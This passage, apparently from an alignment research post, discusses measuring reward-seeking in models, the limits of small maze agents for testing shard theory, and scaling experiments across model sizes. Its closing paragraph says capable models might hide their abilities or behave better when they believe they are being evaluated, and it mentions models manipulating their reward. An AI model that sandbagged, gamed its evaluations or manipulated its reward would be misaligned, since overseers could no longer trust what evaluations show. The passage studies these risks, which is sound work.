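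Measuring reward-seeking is the hardest part. Researchers could look for it in a model's written reasoning, but a commenter pointed out that a model can also come to manipulate its reward through small accidental steps. A text classifier would miss this, so researchers should also change the model's beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. The covariance term used by Soubki and colleagues would show how much of each rise comes from selection, and Apollo Research's framework could help identify the training pressures behind it.

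### What small models leave open

A commenter on *Team Shard Status Report* questioned whether small game-playing agents can test shard theory. Almost everyone expects a simple agent to follow the rough habits it learned early in training. The commenter expected that if shard theory is wrong, it is wrong about smarter models, which might stop pursuing those early habits as ends in themselves. An agent that keeps both ring-seeking and cross-seeking in an 8-by-8 maze would therefore surprise few people on either side.

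The maze designs can give evidence against simple versions of the views, such as the claim that the most reinforced value always spreads into other contexts. They provide much less evidence about agentic shards. A maze agent with two doors can learn that one leads to crosses, but it can't foresee that walking through the other would change what it wants. It also doesn't bargain with itself or put its values into words, so its values largely can't merge in the ways Ngo and Turner describe.

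Larger language models can do more of this, so researchers could repeat the experiments at several model sizes to see whether the result changes with ability. Even then, results from one model may not hold for another. Højmark and colleagues measured a rise in grader-following in o3, but vigji did not find one in Olmo 3 and has published the code, training documents and results so that others can test more models.

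More capable models may also be harder to test. As another commenter on *Physics of RL* noted, a model might protect its goals by hiding its abilities or behaving especially well when it thinks it is being evaluated. The experiments here assume that an agent's choices during a test reveal its values, which is safe to assume of a maze agent but not of such a model.
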